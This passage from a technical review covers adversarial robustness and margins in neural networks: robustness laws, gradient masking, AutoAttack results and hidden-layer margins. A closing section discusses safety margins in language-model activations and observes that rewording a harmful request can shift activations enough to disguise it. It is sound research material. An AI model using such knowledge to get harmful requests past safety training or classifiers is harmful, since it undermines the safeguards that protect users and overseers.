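The law of robustness is also a statement about orders of magnitude. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) gives explicit constants. If the training error is e below σ², the bound is multiplied by e/512. For the 10-million-parameter network, the guaranteed minimum is then below 0.01, which is too small to constrain anything, though the scaling may still be right.

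Isoperimetry is doubtful for photographs, which vary in far fewer directions than they have pixel values. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimate the effective dimension of the images in one CIFAR-10 class at about 10 to 20. If d were 20, nd would be 1 million for 50,000 images, and most image networks would have more than enough parameters. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* drops the assumption and proves a minimum of order n^(1/d) for any bounded distribution, but n^(1/d) is only 1.004 for the same number of images with d = 3,072.

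Finally, the law concerns the Lipschitz constant of the whole function, and the function may be steepest far from any image. A large constant therefore reduces the certified radius but doesn't prove that the boundary is close to the data. Having enough parameters doesn't guarantee a good result either, since a larger version of LipNeXt had lower certified accuracy than a smaller one.

Bubeck and Sellke left open how the law relates to robustness on new inputs, and More and colleagues take up that question. They begin with an inequality for a function with Lipschitz constant L and perturbations of length up to ρ. If the mean squared error on the clean training set is E, the error under the worst perturbations is at most (√E + Lρ)². On new inputs, no function can have an expected error below σ², with or without an attack. Hence

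robust error on new inputs − robust error on the training set ≥ σ² − (√E + Lρ)².

Suppose σ² = 0.36, which corresponds to one label in ten being wrong at random, and E = 0.04. With Lρ = 0.1, the robust training error is at most 0.09, so the gap is at least 0.27. The function looks robust on its training set because it is smooth, but it has fitted noise that won't recur. Most of this gap is ordinary overfitting, since the same inequality gives a gap of at least 0.32 with no perturbation.

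More and colleagues then ask whether requiring robustness changes the minimum Lipschitz constant. Over the whole class of functions, this minimum stays of order n^(1/d), but for functions with small robust loss, the bound also depends on the perturbation radius. This connects the two subjects mathematically but doesn't yet explain how particular networks behave.

### The case that accuracy and robustness conflict

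Perhaps no training method could produce large margins without losing accuracy. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras and colleagues constructed a problem for which this is provably true. One feature of each input equals the label, +1 or −1, with probability 0.95 and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each of the other d features is random, with standard deviation 1 and a mean of η times the label, where η is small, so each is nearly useless on its own.

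With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the average of the weak features has a standard deviation of 0.01. Its mean is three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so its sign predicts the label 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can move the mean for a positive example from 0.03 to −0.03. The weak features then have the same distribution as those of a negative example, and a classifier that uses the average's sign is nearly always wrong. A classifier that uses only the strong feature withstands this attack but is at most 95% accurate.

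They prove that no combination avoids the conflict. In this example, any classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. Adjusting a margin penalty can only move the classifier along this trade-off, much as adjusting C does.

An experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, described in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, suggests that real networks rely on such features. They trained a network only on adversarial examples, labelled with the wrong classes that the perturbations were designed to produce. The images looked mislabelled to people, but the network still did well on ordinary test images, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that help predict the class of ordinary images.

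### How far apart the classes are

Yang and colleagues argued in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that the classes in standard image datasets are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. They measured the smallest distance, in the maximum norm, between any two training images with different labels, with pixel values ranging from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Usual budget | Closest images of different classes | Half that distance |
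|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |

If a classifier gives each input the label of the nearest image in the dataset, every image in the dataset is at least half the smallest distance between differently labeled images from the decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, such a classifier would label all of those images correctly and withstand perturbations more than three times the usual budget. Yang and colleagues conclude that the conflict between accuracy and robustness seen in practice comes from the training methods and that better ones could reduce it.

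The measurements rule out one explanation of fragility, that images of different classes lie too close together for any boundary to be far from both. They also show that perfect robust accuracy is possible on these images, but not whether anyone can learn a classifier that does as well on new ones. Copying the label of the nearest training image is a poor way to classify new photographs, since two pictures of cats may have very different pixels.

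The problem from Tsipras and colleagues shows that a sample can be well separated even when no classifier can be both accurate and robust on new examples from the same source. Suppose one draws 50,000 examples from it, half of each class. Any two of them differ by random amounts in 10,000 features, and some of those differences are large, so even the closest pair with different labels is about 4.4 apart in the maximum norm, more than 70 times the attacker's budget of 0.06. This dataset is extremely well separated by Yang and colleagues' test because random points in many dimensions are far apart regardless of their labels.

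Distances between images can also overstate how far the decision boundary should be from each image. Two ImageNet photographs typically differ by a Euclidean distance of about 130. According to *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations of length 30, designed to fool adversarially trained networks, also changed what people saw in the pictures. Random perturbations of the same length did not. For some images, then, the boundary people draw is much closer than half the typical distance between photographs. A perturbation of 30 is still far larger than most robustness tests allow, so this doesn't justify the usual failures on those tests.

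The question is still open for photographs, but the results for certified networks somewhat favour Yang and colleagues. Training BRONet on extra generated images raised both its clean and its certified accuracy, so at least part of the apparent conflict between the two came from a shortage of data.

### What a network accepts as a cat

Salvatore and colleagues look for the cause of small margins in images far from the training set. For each class, they define the network's perceptual manifold as the set of all possible images that the network assigns to that class with a probability above 0.9. To sample from this set, they start with random noise and repeatedly adjust the pixels to raise the probability of the class until it passes the threshold. They generate up to a million images this way and measure how many dimensions the images occupy.

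Their main measure is the participation ratio. If the samples have variances λ₁, λ₂, … along their principal directions, it is

(Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ².

If the variance is equal in ten directions and zero in all others, the ratio is 10. If two directions have variances of 1 and 0.1, the ratio is 1.2, because the second direction has little of the variance. The table compares the network's set for a class with ordinary photographs of that class.

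| Network | Values per image | Network's set | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Most robust networks, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text, gave about the same figure for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom". Most of the sampled images look like noise to people. Salvatore and colleagues call the mismatch "exponential misalignment" because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension.

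They argue that this explains adversarial examples. If the set of images that a network confidently calls cats extends in nearly every direction, any picture of a dog must be close to it. In a simplified model, where the set is a d-dimensional ellipsoid in a D-dimensional space, the average squared distance from a random image to the set is (D − d)/6 plus a term that depends on the ellipsoid's width. For D = 3,072, this average falls from about 500 when d is small to about 50 when d = D.

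On this account, a small input margin is a symptom of a network that confidently assigns a vast number of meaningless images to its classes. Pushing the boundary away from the training images corrects this only near those images. The account predicts that the set of images confidently assigned to each class has a lower dimension in robust networks. Salvatore and colleagues found this pattern in 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%, and again on ImageNet. Networks with lower-dimensional sets also needed larger changes to turn random noise into a confident member of a class. For a few of the lowest-dimensional classes in the most robust networks, these changes even produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer.

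The sampling method may produce much of this striking correlation. Each sample starts as random noise, which varies about equally in all 3,072 directions, and is adjusted until it passes the threshold. A fragile network needs only a tiny adjustment, so its samples remain almost pure noise and have a participation ratio close to 3,072. A robust network needs a large adjustment, which leaves more of a common pattern in the samples. A high dimension would then be another measure of how easily small changes affect the network, rather than an independent cause of fragility.

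The threshold also affects the comparison. Robust networks typically give correctly classified test images a probability of only 60% to 70%, so many real photographs fall outside their sets. Doubling all of a network's scores would raise its confidence and enlarge every set without moving the decision boundary. For CLIP, the threshold is a similarity of 0.6, but matching photographs usually score about 0.3.

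The distances in the simplified model are also larger than those in real attacks. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, four times the length of the longest perturbation that the usual budget of 8/255 allows on CIFAR-10. One network in the study had a robust accuracy of 43% although its sets still had participation ratios between about 1,400 and 3,000, so a network can evidently be considerably robust while these dimensions are still far from those of photographs.

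A direct test would be to train a network to have lower-dimensional sets, without showing it any adversarial examples, and then attack it. If the network became more robust, the lower dimension would look like a cause of robustness, and the margins near the training images would grow as a consequence. None of the 18 networks was trained this way.

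## Whether measured margins survive strong attacks

The views described so far all depend on values for input margins, which nobody can compute exactly for a large network. Researchers instead rely on certificates, attacks or linear estimates, and each method can be wrong in a different way.

### What an estimate is evidence of

If an attack changes a network's prediction with a perturbation of length r, the input margin is at most r, while a certificate of radius r guarantees that the margin is at least r. A linear estimate, which divides the score by its slope at the data point, can be larger or smaller than the true margin.

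Suppose the input is a single number, the data point is x = 0, and a positive score means the correct class. The score is 1 + 0.01x up to x = 0.1, then drops by 100 per unit of x. It reaches zero at about x = 0.11, so the true margin is about 0.11.

| Method | Result | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate: score divided by the steepest slope anywhere, 1/100 | 0.01 | The margin is at least 0.01 |
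| Attack that tries a move of 0.2 in each direction | 0.2 | The margin is at most 0.2 |
| Linear estimate: score divided by the slope at x = 0, 1/0.01 | 100 | Nothing |

The linear estimate is about 900 times too large here, but it can also be too small. If the score instead fell by 10 per unit over the first 0.05 to the right, then by 0.1 per unit, and never fell to the left, the estimate would be 0.1 but the true distance would be 5.05.

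The first score would also defeat a simple gradient attack. At x = 0 the score falls slightly towards the left, so an attack with a budget of 0.2 moves left, away from the boundary, and ends at −0.2, where the score is still 0.998. Trying random starting points would soon find the boundary in this example, because a quarter of the points within the budget lie beyond 0.1, where the slope leads straight to it. But with 3,072 pixel values, the region of starting points that lead to the boundary can be far too small to hit by chance.

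Accuracy under attack is likewise only an upper bound on robust accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly with an input margin above the budget. Certified accuracy is a lower bound. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes an MNIST network for which the two bounds nearly meet. At a budget of 0.3 in the maximum norm, the network classified 93.96% of test digits correctly under the paper's attacks, and a verifier had proved that its robust accuracy was at least 93.32%. For the networks with the best scores on photographs, researchers usually report only the upper bound.

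### Gradient masking

Gradient masking makes a network look robust because its gradients don't guide the attack to adversarial perturbations that still exist. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) reviews the best-known kind, which Athalye and colleagues called "obfuscated gradients" in 2018. Defences of this kind include a step that has no useful gradient, add randomness, or make the gradients vanish or explode. Researchers broke these defences with attacks adapted to each one.

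Large scores alone can cause masking. For two classes and an output margin M, the cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^(−M)), and its gradient with respect to the input is

−(gradient of M) / (1 + e^M).

At M = 10, the divisor is about 22,000. Multiplying all the scores by 100 raises M to 1,000 and makes the gradient so small that a computer rounds it to zero. The boundary and every prediction stay the same, but an attack that follows the cross-entropy gradient no longer has a direction to move in.

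Croce and Hein found this effect in a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues (2019), who also trained for a large distance from the decision boundary. The network classified 81.30% of clean images correctly. A strong attack on the cross-entropy loss reduced accuracy only to 79.67%, while a combination of different attacks reduced it to 40.22%. Dividing the network's scores by a constant was enough to make the cross-entropy attack much more effective. Atzmon and colleagues had reported 43.17% accuracy under attack, so they had evidently not relied on the unscaled cross-entropy attack.

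A margin penalty could produce masking in several ways. A penalty on the linear estimate falls when the boundary moves away from a training point, but also when the score becomes flatter at that point without the boundary moving. In the one-dimensional example, the estimate of 100 would meet any target distance up to 100, even though the boundary is only 0.11 away. A penalty on the output margin rewards large scores, which shrink the cross-entropy gradient.

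Measuring the distance with an attack avoids the linear estimate but has a similar weakness. If the search misses a nearby perturbation, the measured margin is too large, and the example may pass the threshold and drop out of the penalty. Training can therefore reduce the loss either by moving the boundary or by making the search less effective. MMA, which gives each example its own perturbation budget, has this problem because, as Ding and colleagues acknowledge, its search is not guaranteed to find the shortest perturbation. The search also stops where a smoothed version of the score gap reaches zero. With ten classes, the correct class can still lead there by as much as ln 9, or about 2.2, so the distance used in training is not a strict upper bound on the margin.

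Ma and colleagues describe a subtler kind of masking. Many attacks try to increase the rival class's score minus the correct class's score, but the direction that raises the rival score can be the opposite of the one that lowers the correct score. Suppose moving right lowers the correct score by 3 per unit and the rival score by 1. The difference rises by 2 per unit, so the attack moves right. If the correct score then levels off, the attack gets stuck, even though the rival score would have overtaken the correct score a short way to the left.

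Ma and colleagues' attack first follows only one of the two scores, alternating between them on successive restarts, and then switches to the difference. On a network with standard adversarial training, following one score alone made the attack weaker, as expected. On four other defences, raising only the rival's score worked better than attacking the difference. For six of 17 defences published since 2018, robust accuracy was more than two percentage points lower under the new attack than under the best earlier single attack. The usual checks for obfuscated gradients do not detect this problem. Ma and colleagues name label smoothing, which trains the network to give slightly uncertain answers, as a major cause.

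### AutoAttack and the published record

Because so many evaluations had failed, Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each defence:

- The first is a version of projected gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss that sets its own step size. It starts with large steps, halves them when progress slows, and continues from the best point found so far.
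- The second uses the same search with a different loss, the score gap divided by the difference between the highest and third-highest scores. For scores of 10, 6 and 2, the ratio is 4/8. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves it at 4/8, so large scores cannot hide the gradient. This attack aims at nine rival classes in turn.
- The third is the fast adaptive boundary attack, which also aims at nine rivals in turn.
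- The fourth, Square Attack, searches at random and uses no gradients.

Croce and Hein used AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, to test 49 published networks without random components. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one of the networks. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. The robust accuracy of one MNIST defence fell from 64.25% to zero.

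The next table shows what happened to networks trained for distance from the boundary, with two standard methods for comparison. All figures are percentages.

| Network | Norm and budget | Published | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMA, CIFAR-10 | Maximum, 8/255 | 47.18 | 41.44 |
| MMA, CIFAR-10 | Euclidean, 0.5 | 66.18 | 66.09 |
| MMA, MNIST | Maximum, 0.3 | 92.59 | 91.40 |
| Atzmon and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Maximum, 0.031 | 43.17 | 40.22 |
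| Atzmon and colleagues, MNIST | Maximum, 0.3 | 97.35 | 90.85 |
| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | Maximum, 8/255 | 47.04 | 44.04 |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | Maximum, 0.031 | 56.43 | 53.08 |

The margin-trained networks kept most of their measured robustness under strong attacks, unlike some other defences, which collapsed. MMA's Euclidean result hardly changed, but its best-known result, for the maximum norm on CIFAR-10, was almost six points too high.

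That error changes the comparison between methods. Ding and colleagues had also tested TRADES with the 320 attacks they used on MMA. It scored 52.9%, and what appears to be the same network later scored almost exactly the same under AutoAttack. So their attacks were strong enough for TRADES but not for MMA, and the gap between the two methods grew from about six points to almost twelve under AutoAttack. MMA had led ordinary adversarial training by less than a point. Croce and Hein did not retest the network that Ding and colleagues trained for that comparison, but if it lost three points, as the adversarially trained network in the table did, it would now be ahead of MMA.

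MMA's accuracy was 50.26% when the second attack could target any rival class, but 41.74% when it targeted nine rivals in turn. The same change in the attack changed the adversarially trained network's accuracy by less than two points. Near the images, MMA's scores apparently direct untargeted attacks towards the wrong rival. MMA's training search doesn't target particular rivals either, so it probably missed the same perturbations.

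DyART, MMA's successor, did better, with 63.89% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 93.69% clean accuracy. The original penalty by Elsayed and colleagues is in neither Croce and Hein's main results nor the standard public ranking, so the evidence for it still comes mostly from tests with the weak attacks of 2018.

### The best scores now

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, maintain that ranking, with a separate list for each dataset, norm and budget. The best networks in each list are as follows, in percent:

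| Dataset | Norm and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Maximum, 8/255 | 93.68 | 73.71 | WideResNet-94-16 |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean, 0.5 | 95.54 | 84.97 | WideResNet-70-16 |
| CIFAR-100 | Maximum, 8/255 | 75.22 | 42.66 | WideResNet-70-16 |
| ImageNet | Maximum, 4/255 | 78.62 | 59.68 | Swin-L, a transformer |

As of May 2026, the newest networks in these lists were from 2024. There is no list for Euclidean perturbations on ImageNet, but in 2020 Croce and Hein measured 28.3% robust accuracy there for an adversarially trained network, with perturbations of Euclidean norm up to 3.

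None of the leading networks was trained with an explicit target distance. The first comes from Bartoldson and colleagues' study of how adversarial robustness grows with scale. The leaders on the CIFAR-10 Euclidean list and on CIFAR-100 come from Wang and colleagues, who combine adversarial training with images generated by diffusion models. The ImageNet leader is a large transformer that was first trained to fill in hidden parts of images.

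The lists also contain some fairly direct comparisons. For one method and network size on CIFAR-10, extra training data raised robust accuracy at 8/255 from 57.14% to 65.87% and also raised clean accuracy. With another method, enlarging the network from WideResNet-28-10 to WideResNet-70-16 raised robust accuracy from 60.73% to 64.20%, but a still larger network reached only 64.58%.

MMA is the lowest-ranked defended network in both CIFAR-10 lists. It is also one of the smaller ones, which partly explains its rank, though a ResNet-18, also small, reaches 52.48% robust accuracy in the maximum norm. DyART ranks 18th. Wang and colleagues reached 67.31% with the same architecture, 3.4 points more than DyART, but with clean accuracy 1.3 points lower. The training data may have differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the margin loss, but it does show that a network can be more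 robust than DyART without a margin loss.

The best of these figures are still upper bounds, and some have already changed. RobustBench is meant to report the lowest robust accuracy anyone has demonstrated, and it accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence as well as from AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack for a network called MeanSparse, but RobustBench lists it at 73.10%, probably because of a later, stronger attack. The lower figure puts MeanSparse second in the CIFAR-10 maximum-norm list instead of first.

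Robustness also still reduces accuracy on clean images. Bunzel compared 186 defended networks with ordinary ones. The ten CIFAR-10 networks most robust in the maximum norm averaged 93.65% clean accuracy, about six points below the best ordinary network. On ImageNet, the difference was 13 points. Some of that difference comes from architecture, but defended ImageNet networks still averaged 8.5 points below ordinary networks of the same design.

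### Output margins as a ranking

The best evidence that easily computed margins are informative about robustness comes from Ngnawé and colleagues. They call a network margin-consistent if ranking images by output margin gives the same order as ranking them by input margin. They prove that a network is margin-consistent if and only if, for every perturbation budget ε, some threshold on the output margin separates the images with input margins up to ε from the rest.

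If the two orders agree, the output margin of the most distant image within ε of the boundary works as the threshold. If they disagree for some pair of images, any ε between their input margins puts only the nearer image within ε of the boundary. That image has the larger output margin, so no threshold can separate the pair correctly.

Real networks satisfy the condition only approximately. Ngnawé and colleagues ran the fast adaptive boundary attack on all 10,000 test images for each of 32 robustly trained networks and compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when they agree completely. The table also gives the share of robust images that the output margin wrongly flags as vulnerable when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the images that are vulnerable at 8/255.

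| Networks | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the right order | Robust images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 on CIFAR-10 | 0.68 to 0.82 | 84% to 91% | 13% to 33% |
| 13 on CIFAR-100 | 0.74 to 0.85 | 87% to 93% | 12% to 30% |
| DyART, CIFAR-10 | 0.43 | 72% | 83% |
| MMA, CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 64% | 83% |

For most robustly trained networks, one pass through the network gives a good idea of which images are most fragile. Ngnawé and colleagues report similar results for ImageNet and for networks trained against Euclidean perturbations. They can also estimate a network's robust accuracy on the whole test set by attacking only 500 images. They find the output margin that best separates the fragile images from the robust ones, then use it as a threshold to classify the rest.

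The two clear exceptions are the networks trained explicitly for large input margins. Overall robustness doesn't explain their lower τ. DyART has a robust accuracy of 63.89% and a τ of 0.43, while a much weaker adversarially trained network has a robust accuracy of 36.91% and a τ of 0.75. One of the two networks with the highest τ on CIFAR-100 was trained with a method intended to reduce excessive margins.

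Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that margin consistency arises when the layers before the last preserve distances near each image, up to a constant factor, at least in the direction of the boundary. Their measurements fit this explanation, since larger input perturbations tend to produce larger changes in the last hidden layer, and these changes are associated with larger output margins. A small Lipschitz constant does not by itself ensure margin consistency. With a constant of 1, one image could have an input margin of 1 and an output margin of 0.9, while another has an input margin of 2 and an output margin of 0.5. Both are consistent with that constant, but the image with the larger input margin has the smaller output margin.

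Margin training might weaken the relationship because it acts mainly on the loss at the boundary and constrains the score at the image less. For MMA, measurement error may also contribute. Ngnawé and colleagues used the version of the boundary attack that doesn't target particular classes. In Croce and Hein's tests, this version left MMA with 47.18% robust accuracy, almost six points more than AutoAttack did. For TRADES, the difference was less than one point. Some of MMA's measured input margins are therefore too long, and the true correlation could be higher or lower than the measured one.

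The last hidden layer of these two networks contains more information about distance than their output margins show. Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small network on 5,000 images to predict the input margin from that layer's activations. This raised τ from 0.28 to 0.57 for MMA and from 0.43 to 0.62 for DyART, and the share of robust images wrongly flagged fell to 51% and 33%. Replacing the output margin with the exact margin at the last hidden layer raised τ only to 0.32 and 0.45.

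If a network is margin-consistent, its output margins can be used to rank images by robustness, but they are little help in judging which of two networks is more robust, because the scale differs. To catch 95% of fragile CIFAR-10 images, the threshold had to be 1.69 for one network and 11.04 for another, so an image with an output margin of 5 would be classed as safe in the first and fragile in the second. The ranking also has to be checked against an attack first, so any errors in that attack affect the check. Ngnawé and colleagues tested the ranking mainly on ordinary images. The adversarial examples from their attack had tiny output margins because the attack stops at the boundary. An attacker could make the output margin larger by going further past the boundary.

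### Protection in another norm

As with certified radii, a margin in one norm often guarantees too little in another to be useful. A margin of 8/255 in the maximum norm guarantees a Euclidean margin of only 0.031, far below the usual budget of 0.5, because a Euclidean perturbation can be concentrated in a single pixel value. Conversely, a Euclidean margin of 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image guarantees a maximum-norm margin of only about 0.009, or 2.3/255, compared with the usual budget of 8/255.

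These are worst cases, and the actual margin may be much larger. But linear classifiers show that the ranking of two classifiers can reverse. Let both have a weight vector of Euclidean length 1. The first uses a single pixel value and gives an image a score of 0.4. The second uses all 3,072 values equally and gives the image a score of 1. Dividing by the dual norms gives the distances to the boundary:

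| Classifier | Euclidean margin | Maximum-norm margin |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel value | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| All pixel values equally | 1.0 | 0.018 |

The first classifier withstands every perturbation of 8/255 in the maximum norm but not every Euclidean perturbation of 0.5. The reverse is true of the second. Training that moves weight from many pixels to a few could therefore increase one margin while reducing the other.

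RobustBench's main lists test each network only against the norm in its own category, so they don't show how much protection carries over. Its tests on corrupted images give some indirect evidence. Two CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture and method, one trained against Euclidean perturbations and one against the maximum norm, classified 88.23% and 82.82% of corrupted images correctly. An ordinary network scored 73.46%. Training against either norm thus went with better average accuracy on changes such as noise and blur, which neither norm describes well, but the choice of norm made a difference of more than five points. (The Euclidean network was also 3.5 points more accurate on clean images, which explains some of the gap.)

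The average hides some failures. On images with the heaviest artificial fog, an ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while three networks trained for the maximum norm classified 22.0%, 31.1% and 38.8% correctly. A network with a larger margin in the maximum norm can therefore be much less robust to a change that people handle easily. This doesn't contradict the measured margins, because fog changes many pixels by more than 8/255.

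### What a margin claim should report

The cases above suggest what someone who claims to have increased a network's input margins should measure:

- **Margins on test images, in a stated norm and pixel scale.** The share of images beyond each of several budgets is more useful than an average, which a few very distant images can inflate.
- **The kind of bound.** If both an attack and a certificate are available, the gap between their results shows how much is still unknown. A linear estimate should be compared with an attack on the same images.
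- **Several different attacks.** These should include AutoAttack, attacks aimed at each rival class, a search without gradients, perturbations borrowed from other networks, and an attack designed for the defence.
- **A control network.** It should have the same architecture and training data but no margin term, and it should face the same attacks. Otherwise a gain could come from size or data. The attacks should also be strong enough for both networks, since those that gave the right figure for TRADES gave the wrong one for MMA.
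- **Clean accuracy, next to that of an ordinary network of the same design.** Without this comparison, readers can't tell how much accuracy the larger margins cost.
- **Results in at least one other norm.** If the claim is about robustness in general, it also needs tests on changes that no small budget covers, such as fog.

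## Whether margins inside a network protect it

An attacker usually changes a network's input, but many of the margins researchers measure or try to enlarge are distances between activations or between sets of weights. A large margin at a hidden layer protects directly against changes to that layer's activations. Its protection against changes to the input depends on the layers between the input and that hidden layer.

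### From a hidden layer back to the input

Let m be an input's hidden-layer margin at some layer, and let K be a Lipschitz constant for the layers below it. An input perturbation of length r moves the activations by at most Kr, and the prediction cannot change until they have moved by at least m. Hence

input margin ≥ m/K.

Xu and colleagues used the same argument to prove their lemma for kernels. The sharper certificate of Tsuzuku and colleagues is this bound applied at the last hidden layer.

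Suppose the margin at a hidden layer is m = 3, and the layers before it stretch distances by at most a factor of K = 6. Then no input perturbation shorter than m/K = 0.5 can change the prediction. In a ReLU network, doubling all the weights and offsets that lead into the hidden layer and halving the weights that lead out of it doubles every activation at that layer but leaves every score the same. The hidden-layer margin rises to 6, but K rises to 12, so the guaranteed distance is still 0.5. Reporting only the hidden-layer margin would make the network seem twice as robust.

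Dividing m by the spread of the activations, as Jiang and colleagues do, cancels the doubling. But it doesn't replace K, because activations can vary only modestly over ordinary images and still change sharply when an image is altered slightly in an unusual direction.

The bound can also be far smaller than the actual input margin. In the earlier network with one input x, where the score is 10x for positive x and x for negative x, K is 1. The two training points have hidden-layer margins of about 1 and 0.5, and input margins of 1 and 5. The bound is therefore nearly exact for the first point but ten times too small for the second.

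Using a later layer never improves the guarantee if K is a product of the layers' constants. Suppose the next layer has constant k and margin m′. A change of size m at the current layer can alter the prediction, and it moves the next layer's activations by at most km, so km is at least m′. The next layer's bound, m′/(kK), is therefore no larger than m/K. The only advantage of a later layer is that its margin is easier to compute.

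### Training for margins at every layer

Elsayed and colleagues tried to enlarge hidden-layer margins directly. For a hidden layer, their loss divides the score gap by its slope with respect to that layer's activations instead of the pixels. It then sums the shortfalls from the target γ over the chosen layers. For each of three norms, they trained one network on MNIST with the penalty at the input only and another with it at all the hidden layers and the output.

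The networks with the penalty at many layers did better in every comparison: with wrong training labels, with few training examples, and under both single-step and iterated gradient attacks. Elsayed and colleagues concluded that margins at hidden layers help. The result for the attacks is surprising, because the input-only loss is the only one that estimates the distance an attack has to cover.

The weight updates suggest another explanation, because each update holds the slopes constant. Suppose a training example falls short of the target at every layer, with slopes D₁, D₂, …. For a given rival class, the penalty then moves the weights in the direction that increases the score gap, in proportion to 1/D₁ + 1/D₂ + …. Adding another layer's term to this sum changes the size of the example's contribution to the update but not its direction. At the output, the activations are the scores themselves,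 so the slope is the same for every example and the term is an ordinary hinge loss on the output margin.

The target on MNIST was 200 or 1,000, the same at every layer, so the output term keeps raising the score gap until it reaches at least 200. Gaps near that size would cause gradient masking, so a white-box attack could fail even if the boundary had not moved. One of the margin networks beat a standard adversarially trained network under a white-box attack, but adversarial training has held up well under stronger attacks, so the margin network probably ranked higher because the attack was weak.

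Large scores can't explain all the gains, because the margin networks also did better against perturbations borrowed from another network, which do not depend on the margin networks' gradients. An output penalty alone does not reproduce all the gains either, since with wrong labels the networks with the penalty at many layers ranked above one trained with an ordinary hinge loss. On CIFAR-10, the margin networks had larger linear estimates of the distance to the boundary than networks trained with cross-entropy at all three layers measured. Because of the scaling problem, however, only the estimate at the input bears on robustness to input changes.

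### The all-layer margin

Wei and Ma, in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification via an All-Layer Margin* (2019), let a perturbation act on every layer at once. At layer i, it adds a vector whose length is δᵢ times the length of that layer's input. The all-layer margin of a training example is the smallest value of

√(δ₁² + δ₂² + …)

that makes the network misclassify it.

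This way of measuring size also connects the margin to the weights. Changing a layer's weight matrix by ΔW moves the layer's output by at most the size of ΔW times the length of the layer's input. Changes to the weight matrices that cause a misclassification must therefore have a combined size of at least the all-layer margin.

Wei and Ma mainly wanted to explain why networks predict well on new data. Their bound depends on the all-layer margins of the training examples, and so on how sensitive the network is at those examples, whereas the bound of Bartlett and colleagues uses a product of Lipschitz constants. Wei and Ma extended their bound to perturbed inputs by using the smallest all-layer margin within the perturbation budget around each training example.

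They also turned the idea into a training method. Each step searches for harmful perturbations of the activations at all layers, then updates the weights to reduce the loss under those perturbations. Networks trained this way were more accurate on clean test images than strong baselines. Combining the method with adversarial training also improved robust accuracy, but that training perturbed the images as well, so the hidden perturbations only supplemented the usual defence.

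The all-layer margin does imply something about inputs. If the first layer has Lipschitz constant k₁, an input change of length r moves its output by at most k₁r, which corresponds to a δ₁ of at most k₁r/‖x‖. A change that causes a misclassification must then have a length of at least

all-layer margin × ‖x‖/k₁.

If the all-layer margin is 0.01, the input has length 10 and k₁ = 5, the guaranteed distance is 0.02. The formula uses only the first layer's constant, k₁, because the margin already reflects the sensitivity of the later layers. But nobody can compute the all-layer margin of a large network exactly, so the formula is not a practical certificate.

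### Distances between requests in a language model

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each layer computes a list of several thousand activations for every token. To study safety, researchers record the activations for harmful and harmless requests and fit a hyperplane between the two groups. Some call the distance from the activations to the hyperplane the model's safety margin, because they think a larger distance makes it harder to disguise a harmful request as harmless.

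In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured such distances in Qwen3-32B before and after safety training. This model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Their boundary separates prompts that raise a safety issue from ordinary reasoning problems, rather than harmful requests from harmless ones. They projected the activations onto the directions of greatest variation, fitted a linear boundary in that space, and measured each group's distance from its centre to the boundary.

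The researchers compared two of their own training methods with an earlier one, SafeChain. Safety Recomposition rewrites the steps in the model's reasoning that led to an unsafe answer, then trains the model on the revised reasoning. Safety Backtrack keeps those steps and adds a self-check after them. The last two columns of the table are averages over benchmarks, in percent.

| Training | Change in distance, safety prompts | Change in distance, reasoning prompts | Unsafe behaviour | Reasoning accuracy |
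|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 39.8 | 85.8 |
| SafeChain | +0.38 | −5.26 | 38.8 | 77.2 |
| Safety Backtrack | +3.96 | −1.77 | 9.9 | 83.6 |
| Safety Recomposition | +4.99 | −0.68 | 6.1 | 84.9 |

The measured distances agree well with the models' behaviour. The method that moved the safety prompts farthest from the boundary also made the model safest, and the one that moved the reasoning prompts closest to it harmed reasoning the most. But the comparison covers only three trained models, and training could have changed both the distances and the behaviour without one causing the other.

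Like every average margin, the measure can grow even while some prompts stay close to the boundary. It can also grow simply because training makes the activations larger.

m/K also has no useful counterpart here. Users change words, and even a short rewording can change the activations a lot, so no small perturbation budget describes what an attacker can do. A margin between activations protects most directly against changes to the activations themselves, which developers sometimes make deliberately.

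### How steering moves the activations

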